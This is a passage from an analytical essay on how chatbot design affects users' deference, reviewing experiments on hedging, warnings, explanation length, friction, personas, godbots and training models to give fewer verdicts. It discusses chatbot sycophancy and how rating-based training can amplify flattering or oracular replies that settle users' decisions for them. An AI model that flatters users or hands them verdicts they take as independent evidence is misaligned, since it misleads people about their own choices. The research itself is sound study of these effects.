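The other exception is much more ordinary. The woman who was 60% confident had not made up her mind. If three agreements raise her confidence to 99% and she hands in her notice, the chatbot has settled the question for her, even though the answer was her own. Experiments on sycophancy have mostly studied people with a political opinion or a side in a quarrel, so they provide little evidence about someone in her position. Researchers could study people like her by hiding the user's leaning from the chatbot in half of the conversations and telling some users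 whether it knew. If people treat agreement as independent evidence, those who learn that the chatbot knew their leaning should gain less confidence from the same reply.

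## Whether this authority can be raised or lowered by design

The people who build a chatbot partly control whether it can detect which way a user is leaning. They also decide how certain it sounds, how much it writes, whether it has a name and a personality, what the screen shows beside an answer, and what kind of reply its training rewards. They cannot control whether a user already believes in *Bazi* or how badly she wants to leave her job.

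A chatbot's design and what users bring to it overlap somewhat. People who described AI with warmer metaphors made more oracle requests, and they presumably got some of those ideas from chatbots they had used. Researchers can assign design features at random, which they can't do with a user's religion or upbringing, so the evidence on design comes largely from experiments. Some experiments measure how much people say they trust the chatbot, some how often they follow it, and some whether they end up with the right answer. A feature can change one of these without changing the others.

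### Saying "I'm not sure"

An obvious way to lower a chatbot's authority is to have it admit doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people in the US, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two of these groups, half of the replies contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

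People who saw AI replies without hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for people who saw first-person hedges. People without AI gave the same answer 58.4% of the time. The unhedged replies therefore raised agreement by about 22 points, and first-person hedges removed about a quarter of that increase. With first-person hedges, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% of people without AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

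First-person hedges hardly changed how much participants said they trusted the AI. On a five-point scale, they rated its trustworthiness at 3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person ones. But their wish to use it was lower with these hedges, at 2.91 compared with 3.25. Participants who saw first-person hedges also had less confidence in the AI's answers, though they were as sure of their own final answers as those who saw no hedges. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show how far any one person's belief changed.

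Most participants thought the AI had hedged because it couldn't answer that question, for example after finding conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to appear thoughtful or avoid responsibility. Users who think a hedge is only there to avoid responsibility have little reason to check the answer.

### Hedging only when the model is unsure

A better chatbot would hedge when it was likely to be wrong, rather than at random, and speak plainly otherwise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that language models systematically fail to do this, and that people rely too much on wrong answers as a result.

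The models do have some of the information they would need, because they assign probabilities to the possible answers while computing a reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct, made after reading the model's answers and explanations. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's probabilities ranked the right one higher about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the model's ordinary explanations did so only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the model's accuracy.

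In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers followed the wording closely. They then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model gave its answer, to simulate a chatbot that hedges at the right times. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's accuracy.

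Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like most people who consult an oracle, they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An honest hedge can make them appropriately unsure, which is useful if they can then ask someone else, but it doesn't give them the right answer.

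It is also hard to say what an honest hedge would be on the question of whether to resign, which has no answer key.

Newer work suggests that the form of a hedge matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a reply, made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. An intermediate display, which marked uncertain relations within the answer, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They also said they relied more on the AI, including on what it showed about its own uncertainty. They seem to have given the chatbot authority to decide which of its claims needed checking.

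### Warnings that apply to everything

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information. People who saw these messages reported significantly less trust on every trust scale, but they were as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the chatbot as people who had seen no message.

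The result doesn't quite show that the warnings changed only what people said, because someone can be just as confident in a decision to ignore the chatbot and call a doctor. To find out whether a warning works, researchers have to look separately at what people do with good advice and what they do with bad advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw the advice, which was deliberately bad about half the time, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with an added sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the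 final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The researchers scored reliance by dividing the share of helpful advice people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. Someone who follows 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice scores 1.5. If a warning halves both figures, to 30% and 20%, she still scores 1.5, even though she now makes fewer of the AI's mistakes and misses half of the helpful advice she would have taken.

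The interventions tended to reduce reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the added sentence significantly improved the score, and only on the logic questions. The evidence for this improvement is thin (p = 0.04, with no correction for the researchers' many comparisons). None of the interventions significantly changed people's accuracy on either task. The researchers suspect that a fixed warning loses its effect as users get used to it, but their experiment lasted only about ten minutes.

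The jar task also gives some evidence on how often people treat a chatbot's answer as final. People adopted the chatbot's number almost exactly (a weight of advice above 0.99) in 32.7% of the cases where it clearly differed from their first estimate, and moved at least part of the way towards it in 79.7%. The added sentence and the missing final answer both significantly lowered the weight people gave the advice. Participants couldn't check the chatbot's answer because most of the jellybeans in the photograph were hidden, but they also had little at stake.

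### Length, explanations and sources

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the model's explanations. Some participants saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with none. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So part of a chatbot's persuasiveness on factual questions may come from how much it writes, which complicates the learning view. This finding also makes it more plausible that people in the persuasion experiments took a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

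Explanations have a similar drawback whatever their length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that in a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources, and inconsistencies within an explanation, made them rely less on incorrect ones. The 2026 paper also describes research in which people who saw a single explanation trusted it equally whether or not it reflected how the model had reached its answer.

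Sources seem to be the more useful feature because they give users something outside the chatbot to check. But users have to open the sources, and a citation can impress those who never do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of this research, notes that citations can raise trust even when they give a claim little support. In the experiment on medical hedges, one participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer.

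No designer would add inconsistencies to a model's explanations on purpose, but designers could remove them by having the model tidy its explanations before showing them to users. The tidied explanations would read better but might be more dangerous, because users would lose one of the few signs of error they seem to notice.

### Making users think first

If people follow a chatbot because checking takes effort, an interface could make them think before they see its answer. Designers call this *cognitive forcing*. An influential experiment published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, tested it. It asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a healthier replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them,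 wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those who met some friction followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on these questions, so friction restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, accuracy was about the same with friction (57%) and without it (56%), and higher than with no AI (42%). Friction had no significant effect on stated trust.

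Bo and colleagues added another kind of friction by leaving out the final answer. This made people better at resisting bad advice on both tasks. On the jar task, though, it also made them less likely to move towards good advice at all, perhaps because they didn't think the sum was worth doing. They also took significantly longer.

These results fit the explanation that users simply stop checking. If people deferred to the AI because they revered it, waiting 30 seconds should have made little difference. But all these tasks had right answers that people had some chance of finding themselves. Friction might work differently for the woman deciding whether to resign. She has been thinking about it for weeks, and if she is tired of deliberating, she may just switch from a chatbot that makes her deliberate first to one that doesn't.

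### Warmth and persona

A greeting can change how much people rely on a chatbot. *Rel-A.I.* (2024) reports experiments in which models opened their answers with phrases that signalled warmth or competence. People relied 30% more on models that seemed more competent. A polite opening gives no information about whether the answer is right, so this is better evidence than most that manner alone can add to a chatbot's authority.

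In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues described earlier, however, a more human tone made no significant difference when GPT-4o argued with people about their conspiracy theories. Those replies were full of evidence, and a greeting may matter more when the user has little else to judge by. That would match the pattern for the labels "AI" and "human", which had more effect on bare verdicts than on arguments.

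Developers choose these features deliberately. OpenAI describes the default style it set for its models in 2025 as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to an experienced senior professional trusted to use judgment. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that this comparison presents a product as a seasoned colleague and creates risks for its users. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but few users will read the constitution, so any effect on them would have to come through the way Claude talks, which researchers could vary and test.

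### Chatbots that speak as gods

Religious chatbots are the clearest case of designers deliberately giving a chatbot authority. GitaGPT answers through an avatar of Krishna, so a Hindu user who asks about her marriage may receive a language model's guess presented as the words of a god.

This authority comes from users' existing reverence for Krishna, and to someone who doesn't revere him, the avatar is only a cartoon. Believers trust a text that priests and scholars have interpreted for centuries, and the app extends that trust to sentences none of those interpreters has seen. Religious chatbots are therefore good evidence that a designer can redirect existing authority, but not that a designer can create it.

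Users may not notice the difference in quality. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI-generated religious content by Alam and others as evidence that people can prefer AI advice even when experts rate it lower. But people can prefer an answer without obeying it. The studies of godbots described earlier also don't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the words. Researchers could test this by giving believers the same advice in Krishna's voice, in the voice of an assistant quoting the *Bhagavad Gita*, and with no religious reference at all. If people accept it more readily from Krishna than from the assistant, the persona adds authority beyond that of the scripture. The assistant's version would also name the verse, so users could look it up or ask a priest about it.

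### Chatbots that take sides

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, but Cheng and colleagues had access to a three-week trial in which 1,015 Americans talked regularly with one of three chatbots. One chatbot affirmed what participants said, another contradicted them, and a third, balanced chatbot did neither. The researchers counted the oracle requests among the 95,405 messages participants sent.

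Oracle requests made up 5.4% of the messages to the agreeing chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the balanced one. The difference is reliable but small. Participants sent an average of 94 messages each, so taking sides led to about one extra oracle request per person over three weeks. The rates in the three groups followed the same course over the trial, so there is no sign that people came to depend increasingly on a chatbot that took sides.

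Surprisingly, agreement and contradiction had the same effect. If users asked for verdicts because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, the challenging chatbot should have received fewer requests. Perhaps a chatbot that offers opinions of either kind invites people to ask for more, whereas the balanced chatbot gave them no verdict to question. Someone who has just heard that she handled a quarrel badly may well ask "So was I wrong?", which counts as an oracle request.

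This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's behaviour affects how often people ask it for verdicts, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. It doesn't show whether participants believed the verdicts.

### Training a chatbot to give fewer verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also tried to change the answers themselves. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", a less oracular chatbot might describe PhD programmes or help them think about what they want.

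The researchers' simplest method was to add a sentence to the user's message saying what she wanted. Models gave significantly fewer oracular answers when told that she wanted to work the matter out for herself, and they gave more when told that she wanted a quick answer. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals was not enough. The researchers also let each model guess the user's goal. Large commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic guessed that she wanted a quick answer 47% to 58% of the time, while four smaller open models did so at most 8% of the time.

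They then retrained the four open models by *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to produce the preferred kind. In each of 6,821 training examples, the preferred reply left the judgment to the user and the other made it for them. Retraining reduced oracular answers about as much as prompting did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred replies and was also the main judge of the results, so the retrained models may partly have learned to write replies that Gemini classifies as non-oracular. In a separate check, though, Gemini's judgments agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators.

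The retrained models whose oracular answers fell most got the lowest scores from a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people will rate a reply. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which reward models tend to score as less helpful. Human raters also favored oracular replies, but less strongly. They chose the non-oracular reply 46% of the time when asked which of two they preferred. A second group, asked which reply would help them "develop their own interpretation", chose the non-oracular one 53.1% of the time. This was significantly more often than the first group, but not significantly different from an even split.

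The second result casts some doubt on the whole approach. The researchers designed these replies to leave people room for their own judgment, but raters who were asked about this could barely tell them from the replies that gave a verdict. No one measured whether people who received such replies later made fewer oracle requests or decided anything differently.

### What ratings reward

A preference of 54 to 46 sounds too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Developers often turn people's choices into rewards with a formula in which the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. Here that is ln(54 / 46), or about 0.16. In a standard form of training, the model's odds of giving the better-rewarded reply are then multiplied by

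e^(difference in reward / β)

where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues used in their own retraining, the odds are multiplied by e^1.6, or about 5. A model that began by giving verdicts half the time would end up giving them about 83% of the time, although raters preferred them only slightly.

Real training is more complicated than this, because developers combine many kinds of feedback and can choose to reward other things. But several results are consistent with this account. Users gave more approval than usual to the potentially disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues found. First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, so a company that tracked only how often people came back would have removed the hedges. Cheng and colleagues suspect a loop in which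 verdicts lead users to ask for more, and users' approval of those verdicts then feeds into the training of the next model. They have evidence for parts of this loop but haven't observed all of it.

The ratings also depend on what developers ask. The raters' answers shifted by about 7 points when the question changed from what they preferred to what would help them interpret things for themselves. When the 52 people who donated their chat histories were asked how they would like an AI to respond to personal questions, six leaned towards being told what to do, 22 towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and 24 wanted an equal balance. They had just seen the analysis of their own chats, which had embarrassed some of them, so they may have favoured independence more than they usually would. Still, training on these stated wishes would produce a different chatbot from training on thumbs-up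 ratings.

### What developers say they want

Leading developers have published rules for how their models should behave, and those from OpenAI and Anthropic both mention users' autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) calls the assistant a tool for empowering people and says that OpenAI aims, as far as is safe and feasible, to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the tool according to their needs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) applies to the Claude models that the general public uses. Lawfare quotes "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" as one of the constitution's core values, and complains that the document leaves Claude to weigh such values against one another with little guidance. Lawfare also asks whose values these are, since they reflect the individualism of rich Western democracies. Someone whose family makes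 decisions together might not want a chatbot that keeps asking what she herself wants.

A chatbot can respect the autonomy of the woman who asks whether to resign by giving her the verdict she freely chose to ask for. In another sense, it respects her autonomy better by leaving the judgment to her, so a commitment to autonomy doesn't settle how it should answer. OpenAI's emphasis on using the tool according to one's needs seems closer to the first sense, although a user could equally customise ChatGPT to withhold its opinions.

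There is little public evidence on whether models follow these principles when giving personal advice. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI tests its models on a range of prompts, some written by AI and some reviewed by experts. Early results showed better adherence than with the previous May's models, with room for improvement. Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which looks for ways Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. According to an online guide, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, the evaluation covers seven themes, including helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm. A model could score well overall on such a test even if it gave a verdict every time a user asked about her marriage.

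Cheng and colleagues' results are more directly relevant, although they weren't testing compliance. They found that larger and more recent commercial models gave more oracular answers than small open ones. When those models had to predict what someone with a personal question wanted, they often predicted a wish for the fastest possible answer. Those predictions may have been right, but the researchers had no way to ask the people themselves.

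### The case for a straight answer

Some people would find a chatbot designed to seem less like an oracle infuriating. Suppose a woman asks whether she should quit her job, and the chatbot asks what matters to her in a job. If she has already thought about that and wants a second opinion, the reply is evasive. It may also be paternalistic, because it assumes that she can't hear an opinion without adopting it. People often ask friends "What would you do?", and a friend who never answers isn't showing them more respect than one who does. Anthropic's constitution reflects some of this concern, treating the risk that Claude will be unhelpful or too cautious as just as real as the risk that it will do harm.

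Withholding a verdict doesn't remove the chatbot's influence either, because somebody still has to choose which options to list and which considerations to put first. If the chatbot lists four reasons to leave and two to stay, the woman may follow it as readily as she would a plain recommendation, but she will think the idea was her own. With a plain recommendation, she would at least know what to argue with.

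Lower trust also costs people correct beliefs when the system is usually right. The medical experiment makes it possible to estimate how much. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions and hedges without regard to which, the hedges help overall only when

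8.4 × e > 3.0 × (1 − e)

which means that *e* must be above about 26%. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so hedging helped. If it had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same hedges would have cost people about 2.4 correct answers in every 100. For impersonal hedges, the corresponding loss is about 10.

These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. Kim, Liao and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI had answered correctly when they compared whole groups. The calculation also assumes that the AI hedges at random, and a model that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do much less damage. But any measure that lowers trust in all of a chatbot's answers, right or wrong, raises the same concern. A warning that suited the chatbots of 2023 could leave people worse informed if it makes them doubt a much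 more accurate chatbot.

The objection is weaker for personal questions, because nobody knows how accurate chatbots are on them. For these questions, letting users choose is the better reply to the charge of paternalism. Models readily changed their answers when a message stated what the user wanted, so a chatbot could ask a user once whether she would like its opinion or help in forming her own. It could also give a verdict with its conditions, such as advising her to leave in March if her savings will last seven months and to wait if they won't. This would still be an oracular answer under Cheng and colleagues' definition, but she could check the condition it depends on.

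### Which features have worked

The table lists what each feature changed when researchers tested it, and what it left unchanged or nobody measured.

| Feature | What changed | What did not change, or was not measured |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | More correct answers to medical questions, less wish to use the AI | Rated trustworthiness |
| Hedges matched to the model's own confidence (simulated) | Better judgment of which answers were right | Accuracy of people's own answers |
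| Longer explanations | More confidence in the answer | Ability to tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Messages about health risks | Less stated trust | Confidence in decisions about whether to rely on the chatbot |
| A reminder to verify | Less movement towards advice | Accuracy |
| Friction before a suggestion | Less following of wrong suggestions | Overall accuracy, stated trust |
| A balanced chatbot | Slightly fewer oracle requests | Belief in the answers |
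| Prompting or retraining against verdicts | Fewer oracular answers | Users' later requests and decisions |

Designers can therefore make people follow wrong answers less often on questions that have right ones. The best evidence that a design change also made people more accurate is for first-person hedges, though the AI in that case was wrong half the time. On personal questions, designers can change how often a chatbot gives verdicts and, slightly, how often people ask for them. None of these experiments followed people facing a decision like the woman's to see whether a different chatbot would have left them with a different belief about what to do.
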